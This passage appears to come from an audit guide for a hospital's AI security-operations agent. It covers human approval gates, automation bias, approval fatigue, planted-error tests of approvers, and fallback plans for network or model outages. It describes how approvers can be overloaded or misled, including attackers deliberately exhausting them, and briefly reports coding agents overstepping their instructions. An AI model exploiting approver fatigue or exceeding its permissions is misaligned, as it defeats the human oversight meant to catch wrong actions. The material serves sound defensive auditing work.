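*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar workflow built for school and university networks. Fixed rules determine each alert's severity and the response. A low-risk alert goes on a watchlist, and repeated activity can raise its level. A medium-risk alert waits for an administrator's approval. A high-risk alert can lead to immediate containment if the current policy allows it. The language model only writes advice. Only a separate response engine can change the firewall, and it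 rechecks a list of protected addresses before it acts.

If the system stops halfway through an action, it compares its records with the firewall when it restarts. If it can't confirm what happened, it holds the incident for a person instead of repeating the action. Eastmere's gate needs a similar safeguard, because an approval for one isolation shouldn't cause two.

All 96 of Huynh and colleagues' functional tests gave the expected result, including 10 that tested human approval. The tests used simulated alerts in a laboratory, so they show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are good. The researchers didn't measure wrongful responses or the effect on users.

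Their rules would need changing for a hospital. Under them, whether the system waits for approval depends largely on how serious the attack looks, which is not a measure of how much harm the response would do. Eastmere wants a person to decide how to respond to a severe alert about the medication server. Huynh and colleagues recognise a related problem on campus networks, where many people may share one address and blocking it could cut them all off.

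The delays in the experiment are also a reason not to make approval wait for the model. Medium-risk alerts took an average of 31 seconds to process, nearly all of it spent on the model's advice. When eight arrived together, one waited almost two minutes before the model started on it, and the whole batch took five minutes. The model was very small and ran on one ordinary computer, so a hosted model would probably be faster. Even so, the policy can let the analyst see the log lines at once and the summary when it is ready.

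The auditor tests the gate on spare computers and dummy accounts, without involving the model.

| Test | Answer that fails |
|---|---|
| An engineer sends an isolation command from the agent's account straight to EDR | The computer goes offline |
| An analyst approves the isolation of one computer, and an engineer then changes the target | The second computer goes offline |
| An engineer submits yesterday's approval again | The action runs |
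| An engineer adds the target to the protected-asset list after the approval but before the action | The action runs |
| Someone tries to approve a request from the agent's account, or from that of an analyst who is off duty | The gate accepts the approval |
| An engineer requests a password reset instead of disabling the account | The dummy user can no longer sign in |
| An engineer requests an action that has no class | The action runs |

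## Checking that human approval works in practice

Eastmere's approval gate can pass every technical test without stopping a single wrong action, because those tests don't measure whether an analyst would refuse one.

At 03:20, the analyst handling alerts is in the middle of another investigation when she gets a request on her phone to disable a ward nurse's account. In two lines in the chat application, the agent reports that the nurse signed in from an unusual place and that someone has probably stolen her password. The link to the original log lines opens only on a workstation. Approving takes one tap, and the analyst does so after eleven seconds. Refusing would have opened a form that goes to the head of security, who complained last month about a delayed containment.

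The approver had too little time. She relied on a summary written by the system she was supposed to check, which an attacker might have manipulated, and she couldn't see the raw evidence on her phone. She was allowed to refuse, but had reason to expect trouble if she did. On a busier night, she would also have had too many requests.

The auditor can find most of these problems by sitting beside an approver for a shift and looking at the requests on the device the approver uses. She also asks for the last ten refusals and what happened to the people who refused. Interviews are less reliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who flew simulated flights with automated equipment tended to remember seeing warning signs that had not been there.

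### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored simulated flight instruments. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

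On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Missing something because the machine didn't mention it is an omission error, which at Eastmere could leave a wrongful closure undiscovered. Following the machine's wrong instruction is a commission error, which could mean approving a wrongful containment.

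The students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. Warning Eastmere's analysts that the agent makes mistakes may therefore do little by itself. The aid was still useful, because students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

Students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit may check less carefully than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. An experiment with working analysts is the best way to test whether this applies to a security operations centre (SOC).

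### Experiments with security analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft experiment with 167 professional analysts. Each analyst judged whether 25 emails reported by Microsoft staff were malicious. Fifty-six analysts saw the verdict of Microsoft's phishing agent and could read its explanation, while 52 worked without the agent. The other 59 got their emails in the order the agent had chosen, but didn't know an agent was involved. Analysts earned more for being fast and accurate.

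The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Microsoft planted errors. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email wrongly marked "not malicious" and one harmless email wrongly marked "malicious", with a plausible explanation for each verdict. Analysts who saw the verdicts knew roughly how often the agent was wrong.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' errors with the agent | Analysts' errors without it |
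|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | 12% | 18% |
| Correct "not malicious" | 14% | 35% |
| Wrong "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Wrong "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

Correct reassurance prevented many false alarms, but wrong reassurance nearly tripled the share of malicious emails that analysts missed. The differences for "malicious" verdicts could easily be due to chance.

Bono concludes that analysts didn't automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They agreed with more than half of the wrong ones, but the conclusion still seems fair because analysts working without the agent did almost as badly on the same emails, which were probably just hard to judge. Human approval can therefore fail even when the approver isn't biased towards the AI.

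Bono also argues that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it. Microsoft's product closes such emails automatically. But analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails, and automatic closure would catch none of them. Analysts who never saw the verdict caught 83%, which is an argument for hiding it during review. The study comes from the company that sells the agent, and its percentages are imprecise because each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind.

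Smaller studies also found that people can accept wrong advice when it sounds convincing. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, gave 34 people a phishing task and 24 people, none of them professional analysts, an intrusion-detection task. A language model improved their results overall, but they accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded certain, whether or not it was right. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which cybersecurity master's students who used a model did better on routine tasks but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder ones.

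*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared ways of explaining a recommendation. Twelve analysts and twelve students with a security background each sorted 16 simulated alerts. They were right 65% of the time when the screen showed only the system's confidence, and 71% with a short written explanation. They were right 78% of the time with a panel showing what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional explanation. Novices sometimes accepted the written explanations uncritically. Rajhans works for a security supplier, and the figures don't separate alerts where the system's advice was correct from those where it was wrong.

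### What approval rates from coding agents show

The largest published figures on approval come from AI agents that write software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse some requests. But they may reject a plan simply because they want a different program rather than because the plan is dangerous.

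These rates don't show how carefully people check. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Developers also usually know what they asked the agent to do, and many commands affect only their own project. Eastmere's approver decides whether to approve actions against strangers, based on evidence she didn't collect.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence, because the company knew which request testers should refuse. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

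The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. It could also be partly because the people who reached 50 requests were those who clicked fastest. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was using the results to promote an automatic alternative to manual approval. The experiment shows that an approval step can fail badly, but the 13.6% figure is not an estimate for hospital analysts.

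Some users stop reviewing requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the command's effects clear. At Eastmere, the auditor should look for an "always allow" setting and for scripts that analysts have written to approve requests automatically.

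### How many requests analysts can check

Suppose an analyst needs six minutes to check a proposed action, rather than the ten needed to check a flag, because the agent has already collected the log lines. If each of the 29 daily flags led to a proposal, the checks would take 174 minutes a day, or about 3 of the 36 hours of analyst time.

This average doesn't show what happens during an attack. If the agent makes 60 proposals in one hour, an analyst working alone needs six hours to check them. If the proposals arrive once a minute and she takes them in order, she decides on the last one about five hours after it arrives. To clear them all within the hour, she would have to spend one minute on each, or Eastmere would need six analysts handling alerts instead of the one it has at night.

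A burst of proposals might come from a spreading attack, a bad model update or an attacker trying to exhaust the approver. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

Eastmere can reduce the approvers' workload by grouping similar requests. If 40 of the 60 proposals concern computers on which EDR found the same malicious file, one decision could cover all 40. The other 20 would still take two hours to review. Grouping also means that one wrong approval could isolate 40 computers, so a group request should list every target and leave out anything on the protected-asset list.

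The auditor asks for the highest number of approval requests in any hour of the past year and multiplies it by the time a proper check takes. Eastmere fails if the result exceeds the time its staff had in that hour and nobody had planned what to do in that case.

### Reading the approval log

An auditor can't tell from the approval rate alone whether analysts are catching wrong proposals. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A careful analyst who refuses exactly those ten has an approval rate of 99%. A careless analyst who refuses ten at random has the same rate, but has probably approved all or nearly all of the wrong ones.

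The approval rate becomes informative once the auditor knows how many proposals were right. At Eastmere, only about 32% of flags are right. If analysts approved 99% of the resulting proposals, they would refuse about one every three days. The agent would make about 20 wrong proposals a day, and nearly all of them would run.

The same reasoning works for each shift. Suppose Eastmere's day analysts refuse 58% of proposals and take a median of four minutes, but analysts working after 03:00 refuse 8% and take a median of nine seconds. If about 68 of every 100 proposals are wrong at night too, the night analysts refuse at most eight of those and approve at least 60. Before she reports this, the auditor checks whether night-time proposals are wrong that often.

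| Pattern in the log | Possible innocent explanation | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals within seconds | The analyst had already investigated the alert | Whether she opened the evidence beforehand |
| No refusals for weeks | Nearly all the proposals were right | The outcomes of a sample of approved actions |
| Fewer refusals late in a shift | Different kinds of alert arrive at night | Refusal rates for the same kind of alert at different hours |
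| Many approvals in one minute | One decision covered a group of requests | Whether the group had a common cause |
| One analyst refuses far more than the others | He handles the hardest cases | Whether his refusals were right |

Decision time should be measured from when the analyst opens the request, so that it doesn't include time the request sat unread. The log should also record whether she opened the raw evidence. Rajhans recommends recording which explanations an analyst viewed before approving an action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates change with fatigue.

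Eastmere can't use a high approval rate as proof that the agent is accurate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, warns that the assistant's reasoning influenced the analysts, so they were not independent judges of its accuracy.

### Planting wrong recommendations

An auditor can find signs in the log that analysts approve recommendations too easily, but a seeded-error test measures this directly. The auditor has wrong recommendations placed among the real ones, makes sure that none of these can run, even if approved, and counts how many the analysts approve.

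1. Eastmere's management agrees to the test, sets the highest acceptable approval rate, and names a coordinator who can stop it.
2. Two experienced analysts from outside the shift teams write 40 wrong proposals based on past cases. They confirm that the evidence available to an approver is enough to justify refusing each one.
3. Engineers register each planted request with the deterministic policy, which will record an approval but send no command. As a second protection, the identifier behind the ward computer's name on the screen belongs to a spare machine.
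4. They test the interception by approving several planted requests themselves.
5. The coordinator adds about one request a day, across all shifts, and pauses the test if more than three real requests are waiting.
6. The log records whether the analyst approves, refuses, asks a colleague or lets the request time out.
7. The coordinator tells the analyst about the test as soon as she has decided.

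The last step matters because an analyst who believes the false evidence might isolate the ward computer herself through EDR, where the policy can't intercept the command. She might also ring the ward and alarm the staff.

Suppose the analysts approve 12 of the 40 proposals, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 47%. With about 20 wrongful proposals a day, about six would run at the 30% rate, and between about three and nine across the interval. The approval gate would still be of some use, because it would stop about 14 a day.

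If Eastmere had set a limit of two wrongful containments a day, the highest acceptable approval rate would be 10%. The result would fail because even the bottom of the interval is above 10%. Passing is harder, because even one approval in 40 would put the 95% upper bound at about 11%. Eastmere would need either no approvals in 40 or a longer test.

These calculations treat the 40 decisions as independent, although they come from nine people. One careless approver could account for several of the 12. The auditor shouldn't use the test to rank individuals, because an analyst who approves one of four planted requests could have a true approval rate from about 1% to 81%.

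To find the cause of the approvals, she gives the same 40 cases, without the agent's recommendations, to analysts who haven't seen them. If they also want to act in about 12 cases, the evidence is unclear or the analysts need training. If they want to act in only three, the recommendations are probably misleading people.

She also checks how often analysts refuse correct proposals, since an analyst who refuses everything would score perfectly on the planted errors. Proposals to close an alert need a separate test, because false reassurance did the most damage in Bono's experiment. To test them, engineers replay past attacks using dummy accounts that look like staff accounts, so that no real attack goes unattended.

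### Testing staff without deceiving them unfairly

The test deceives employees who are doing stressful work, and the 40 checks take about four hours of their time in total. Eastmere should tell them beforehand that it will sometimes plant false requests, without saying when, and explain why and who will see the results. The testers in Anthropic's study likewise knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring.

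Telling staff about the planted requests will probably make them check more carefully, so the measured approval rate may be lower than it was before. The auditor can estimate the effect by comparing decision times and refusals on real requests before and after the announcement. If Eastmere plants requests permanently, the extra care may last, in which case the test also serves as a safeguard.

Eastmere should report the results by shift and not use them to discipline anyone. Otherwise analysts may start refusing every doubtful recommendation, including those that would contain real attacks. Pressure may not help much anyway. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance, the warning made no significant difference. Pilots who felt responsible of their own accord did check more and make fewer errors, though the researchers found this only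 in a later analysis.

The planted cases can also be useful for training. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security told Help Net Security that teams should practise with deliberately misleading model outputs.

### Changes that might help

Asking for approval less often leaves reviewers more attention for each request. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires, not an experiment with people, to argue that sending 500 actions a day for approval can be less safe than sending five. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 SOC analysts, who preferred tasks to be either fully human or fully automated. If only nine of Eastmere's 29 daily proposals needed approval, checking them would take 54 minutes instead of about three hours.

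Actions that no longer wait for a person's approval need another safeguard, which can also fail. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%. Anthropic says the check shouldn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

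**Independent evidence.** Approvers make better decisions when they can see what the agent did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 960 actions by an office agent. Half of the actions broke a rule the user had set, often because of an earlier step that a simple approval request wouldn't show.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
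|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more evidence. The benefit of organising it is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate was about 8 percentage points but the true difference could be zero. The organised version came from a separate monitor that recorded the agent's actions and did not use the agent's account of them. Similarly, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its automatic check, so that the agent can't use them to cause a bad decision. Eastmere could show the original log lines first on the approver's phone, with the agent's summary underneath.

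**Stated reasons.** A written reason from the agent can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces it. Eastmere could require the approver to choose an action from the log lines, note one fact that supports it, and only then see the agent's recommendation. This would take longer, so it suits a request about a ward computer better than a burst of 60 requests.

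Two approvers who see the same advice don't err independently. If they did, and each let through 30% of wrong proposals, both would approve only 9%, or fewer than two of Eastmere's 20 a day. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation hadn't flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias reduced only the second kind of error.

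A second approver is more likely to help if she has different information from the first and doesn't see the first decision. For the medication server, the analyst can judge whether an attack is under way, and the duty manager knows whether the wards can cope without the server. If both only read the agent's summary, the second approval mostly adds delay.

Whichever change Eastmere makes, the auditor needs a larger test to see whether it worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong approvals from 30% to 15%, she would need about 120 planted requests before the change and 120 after it. At one request a day, each set would take about four months.

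## What happens when the network or the model is lost

Suppose Eastmere's internet link fails at 02:10, four minutes before the thief signs in to the pharmacist's account. Eastmere's email and identity service both run in the cloud, so the thief can still reach them. The record of his sign-in can't reach the SIEM, so no rule compares the two locations. The analyst on duty gets no alert and sees less activity than usual on the screen.

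The auditor asks what the system does while each service on the dependency list is unavailable, and what it does when the service returns. A broken network link cuts off all five services at once, but each can also fail alone, and a procedure written for a broken link may not help when only the model is unavailable.

### Five losses

| Loss | What stops | What continues on old data | Safe state |
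|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | New records, and therefore new alerts | The agent's searches, which cover only records from before the loss | The screen names the silent sources, and the system closes no alert that depends on them |
| Model | Summaries, recommendations and the agent's closures | The agent's earlier notes and verdicts | Alerts wait for fixed rules or a person |
| Identity service | New sign-ins, including those of the agent and the analysts | Sessions that are already open, including a thief's | Clinical staff keep working in open sessions, and analysts use emergency accounts |
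| Approval channel | Requests and answers | Approvals from before the loss, until they expire | No action behind the gate runs; an analyst who wants one uses her own account |
| Action channel | Isolations, releases and account changes | The status on the screen, which may be wrong | The system records the action as not done and tells a person |

Old data is most harmful when telemetry stops. The agent can still search the SIEM, but a search of the past hour returns nothing. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 dismissed nearly all attack alerts when its searches found no results.

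If the identity service fails before anyone ends an intruder's session, the intruder may be able to keep reading email until the session expires. Analysts need emergency accounts that work without that service, with the passwords kept on paper in a safe. Anyone who obtains the paper can bypass the normal sign-in, so every use of these accounts should raise an alarm.

Losing the action channel also prevents analysts from reversing a mistake. If the agent wrongly isolates a ward computer at 02:09 and the link drops a minute later, the EDR software on that computer keeps it isolated, and the release command can't reach it. Engineers therefore need a way to release a computer by hand.

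### Fail open and fail closed

When a control stops working, it fails open if it lets activity through and fails closed if it blocks activity. Security staff often prefer controls to fail closed, while the people who run wards usually want equipment to keep working, but neither rule suits a whole hospital.

| Control | If it fails open | If it fails closed | Reasonable choice for Eastmere |
|---|---|---|---|
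| Mail filter | Staff receive unchecked emails | Referrals and test results arrive late | Deliver the text, hold attachments from outside, and check everything again later |
| Login check for staff outside the hospital | A thief may get in | Staff at home can't work | Fail closed, with emergency accounts for a few people |
| Security software on a computer that supports patient care | Malware may run | Staff lose medication records | Fail open, and tell a person at once |

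The choice depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and whether anyone can correct it. Eastmere can remove a bad email from a mailbox an hour later if nobody has opened it, but it can't take back information a thief has read. Even the login check needs an exception, because a nurse who can't sign in at a ward workstation may be unable to treat a patient.

An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other organisations' websites, shows several of these choices. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score whether each web request comes from a person or a program. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits it uses to decide. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in that file, doubling its size. The software normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded its limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025).

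Cloudflare was running two versions of the software that passes requests to websites. A fault in the tool that scores requests crashed the newer version, which stopped passing traffic and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use it were unaffected.

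Eastmere's software closes any alert that scores below 0.2, so if a crash leaves a zero in place of each score, it will close every alert. The software should record a missing score as missing and send the alert to a person.

Cloudflare's other products failed in different ways. Its email security service kept delivering messages but detected spam less accurately, because it had lost a source of information about internet addresses. It also failed to move some suspicious messages automatically, and Cloudflare dealt with those afterwards. Its login service failed closed, so most people who tried to sign in got an error page, while those with open sessions carried on.

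Staff took time to find the cause because the database produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran elsewhere, went down at the same time by coincidence, and the team at first suspected an attack. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, recorded server errors rather than lost connections, so a test that only checked whether Eastmere could reach its supplier would have missed a fault like this.

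Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. Customers were also locked out of Cloudflare's control panel, because its login page depended on a Cloudflare product that was down. Eastmere's analysts would face the same problem if they had to sign in through the identity service to repair it.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had adopted a third option, which it calls "fail stale". If new settings are unreadable, the software keeps the last ones that worked. If it has none, it fails open or closed, depending on the product. The company also set up backup ways to authorise staff on 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill.

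Failing stale, which means continuing to use the last saved copy, would suit Eastmere's detection rules, because they change slowly. It is riskier for the list of disabled accounts, because a system using yesterday's copy would let in someone whose account an analyst disabled this morning.

### Falling back in a planned order

Graceful degradation means losing functions in a planned order while the essential ones keep working. For a security AI, the plan needs to list substitutes and limit what each may do.

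| In use | What it may do at Eastmere | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Everything its approved classes allow | Internet link, supplier, telemetry |
| Smaller local model | Summarise and rank alerts, but close none | A server at Eastmere, telemetry |
| Fixed rules | Close alerts with a documented harmless cause; isolate an office laptop on which EDR found known malware | Telemetry; the action channel for isolation |
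| People with written procedures | Whatever their own accounts allow | Telephones, paper, emergency accounts |

The easiest mistake is to give the local model the hosted model's permissions, because engineers can switch models by changing one address in the settings. Suppose the hosted model catches 95% of Eastmere's 10 daily attacks and the local one catches 80%. If both may close alerts, switching to the local model raises the number of missed attacks from one every two days to two a day. The auditor therefore replays the same past attacks through each substitute model and checks that the model's permissions match its results.

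A local model also helps less than expected when the link fails. Eastmere's EDR records and sign-in logs arrive over the same link, so the model would have little new data to analyse. It is mainly useful when the hosted model is unavailable but the link still works.

Eastmere has to decide in advance when to switch. It could move to the next substitute after five minutes without a valid answer and return only after the hosted model has worked for half an hour. Without that half-hour wait, a service that recovers and fails every few minutes, as Cloudflare's did, would keep switching Eastmere between two systems with different permissions.

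Government advice on this comes mainly from operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, ventilation and door locks. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries, asks operators to:

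- make sure AI systems can fail without disrupting critical operations;
- keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual work;
- include in their incident plans how to bypass or replace an AI system;
- set thresholds for abandoning the AI, for example if its performance falls too low;
- ask suppliers whether the product can work without constant access to the internet or the supplier's cloud.

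The thresholds matter because a model can become unreliable while still answering. For example, Eastmere could switch to fixed rules if the hosted model closed the alerts for two of that day's planted test attacks.

CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An auditor can test for this by giving an analyst a few past alerts to investigate without the model. CISA and its partner agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

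The guidance is voluntary and sets no time limits or numerical thresholds. It applies directly to Eastmere's ventilation and door controls, and by analogy to the SOC. The analogy is close when the agent can disconnect a medication server.

### How quickly the queue grows

People with written procedures are the last substitute, and there aren't enough of them. Eastmere's 1,000 alerts a day arrive at about 42 an hour. At ten minutes each, two analysts clear 12. If *a* alerts arrive and analysts clear *c* each hour, then after *t* hours the number waiting is

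(*a* − *c*)*t* = (41.7 − 12) × 3 ≈ 89 after three hours.

If the analysts take the oldest alerts first, one that arrives at the end of the third hour waits 7.4 hours. At night, one analyst clears six alerts an hour, and 107 are waiting after three hours. To keep up, Eastmere would need seven of its nine analysts working at once. Alternatively, fixed rules would have to close 71% of alerts by day and 86% at night.

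Taking the most severe alerts first changes which alerts are left in the queue, but not how long it is. For example, the detection tools might rate a tenth of alerts as severe, and that tenth might include 80% of the alerts caused by attacks.

| After three hours, with two analysts | Oldest first | Most severe first |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts waiting | 89 | 89 |
| Severe alerts opened | 29% | Nearly all |
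| Other alerts opened | 29% | 21% |
| Attack alerts opened | 29% | 84% |

When the model is unavailable, the severity rating has to come from the detection tools. It also has to be reasonably good. If alerts rated severe were no more likely than others to show attacks, handling them in order of severity would make no difference.

Some alerts may never reach the front of the queue. The 02:14 sign-in might get only a medium rating, and the analysts would open about one in five medium alerts. Eastmere could reserve two of the 12 hourly checks for the oldest alerts, or raise an alert's rating when another one arrives about the same account. If an attacker sets off more than 12 severe alerts an hour, the severe ones start to queue as well.

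When the system returns, it can read the 89 waiting alerts in minutes. It should start with the severe ones and leave alone any alert an analyst has already decided. If Eastmere prefers to have people check the alerts, two analysts would need about eight hours, because they also have to deal with new flags.

### A model withdrawn while the network worked

Most outage plans assume that something has broken. In June 2026, customers of Anthropic lost two models that were working normally.

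Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A small group of partners used Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control directive that arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

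NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. According to aicentral's *Grounded*, by 9:59 that evening requests to either model returned an error directing users to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

Customers kept their accounts and their access to Anthropic's other models. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant but kept the others. Customers who bought the model through another company lost access too. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

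Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after government approval on 26 June. If Eastmere had depended on Fable 5 and let the weaker local model close alerts for those 19 days, it would have missed about 38 attacks instead of 10.

It is harder to establish how much work stopped. Chandrakant Agrawal, chief executive of AppSquadz, told NDTV that the loss of a model could disrupt entire business processes. That is plausible, but one executive's warning doesn't show how many processes failed. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it heavily. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would probably do more harm.

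An alarm based on the supplier's status page might not have gone off. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the status entry, lists the complete withdrawal of both models as a "Minor" incident. Eastmere needs its own check, such as sending the model a test alert with a known answer every few minutes.

Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute, but it shares a supplier with Fable 5. On 17 June, during the suspension, requests to Opus 4.8 produced more errors than usual for 42 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* lists Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 as affected by a single incident on 3 September. A second model from the same supplier protects Eastmere against the withdrawal of one model, but not against a fault in the supplier's systems.

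Changing models can also change the contract terms, including how long the provider keeps data. In GitHub's product, Anthropic kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days for Fable 5 but kept none for its other models. Eastmere's alerts contain staff names and sometimes patient details, so its lawyers need to approve the substitute model's terms before an outage.

The restored model also behaved differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety filter that blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. This could particularly affect a SOC, because its alerts describe cyber attacks and the filters look for requests about such attacks. Eastmere should record which model answered each alert and repeat its tests when a withdrawn model returns, even if the model's name is the same.

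### Silence, late commands and deliberate outages

Eastmere's dashboard shows a green light when there are no open alerts, so it also stays green when no records are arriving. If alerts arrived at random at Eastmere's average rate, a 20-minute gap would occur by chance about once every three years, so an alarm on such gaps would detect a complete loss quickly with few false alarms. It would miss the loss of one source, such as EDR on the pharmacy's computers, because alerts from other sources would keep arriving. Detecting that requires each source to send a small test record every few minutes and the SIEM to raise an alarm when one doesn't arrive.

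Approval requests have a similar problem if the system is set to run the action after 15 minutes without an answer. On a normal night an analyst usually answers in time, so nobody notices the setting. When the chat application fails, nobody can answer, and every waiting action runs.

A delayed command can also arrive after it is no longer needed. The action channel fails at 02:20, just after the system decides to isolate an office laptop. An engineer collects the laptop, removes the malware and lends it to a ward. At 07:00 the channel recovers, and the old command isolates the laptop while a nurse is using it.

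AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a large outage in October 2025 that began with a late command. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Several copies of a program install the list of internet addresses at which customers can reach it:

1. One copy checked that its list was newer than the installed one, then ran into long delays.
2. Another copy installed a much newer list.
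3. The delayed copy, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer list with its old one.
4. A clean-up process deleted the old list, which left DynamoDB with no addresses at all.

The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to do it by hand. Customers couldn't make new connections to the database for almost three hours. Servers that were already running stayed up, but customers couldn't start new ones, and some couldn't sign in to the page where they manage their services.

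Full recovery took nearly 12 more hours. A system that manages AWS's servers had built up so much work that tasks expired before it could finish them and then rejoined the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Eastmere should likewise release waiting alerts and commands gradually.

Eastmere's approval gate rechecks each action just before it runs, but the EDR supplier's cloud may then store the command until the computer reconnects. The auditor asks the supplier whether such commands expire and whether Eastmere can cancel them.

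A substitute can also fail to start because the broken service is still replying. AWS designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking service if that service didn't respond. During the outage, the service returned invalid data, so the site didn't bypass it and locked out legitimate customers. Eastmere's rule for switching models should therefore test whether an answer is usable.

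An attacker may cause the outage by flooding the internet link or using up Eastmere's allowance of model requests. If the supplier's contract allows 100 requests an hour and Eastmere normally needs 42, about 60 decoy alerts an hour would use up the rest. If Eastmere's software closes alerts when the model doesn't respond, the attacker can work unseen. If it isolates every computer it can't assess, the outage shuts down the hospital. The safe states in the table of losses limit what he gains, because alerts wait and clinical computers keep working.

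The analyst should treat an unexplained loss as a severe alert and look for other signs of an attack. She shouldn't assume there is an attack, since Cloudflare's team lost time by wrongly assuming one. One computer that stops reporting is often more suspicious than a thousand that do, because an intruder may have switched off the EDR software on the machine he is using.

### The disconnection test

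The auditor can't safely cut the hospital's live connections to see what happens, so she uses a test segment, which is a separate part of the network with spare computers, dummy accounts and a copy of the system.

1. Engineers route each of the five dependencies through a firewall, so that they can cut one at a time.
2. For each cut, the auditor writes down the safe state, the alarm she expects and the time limit for it.
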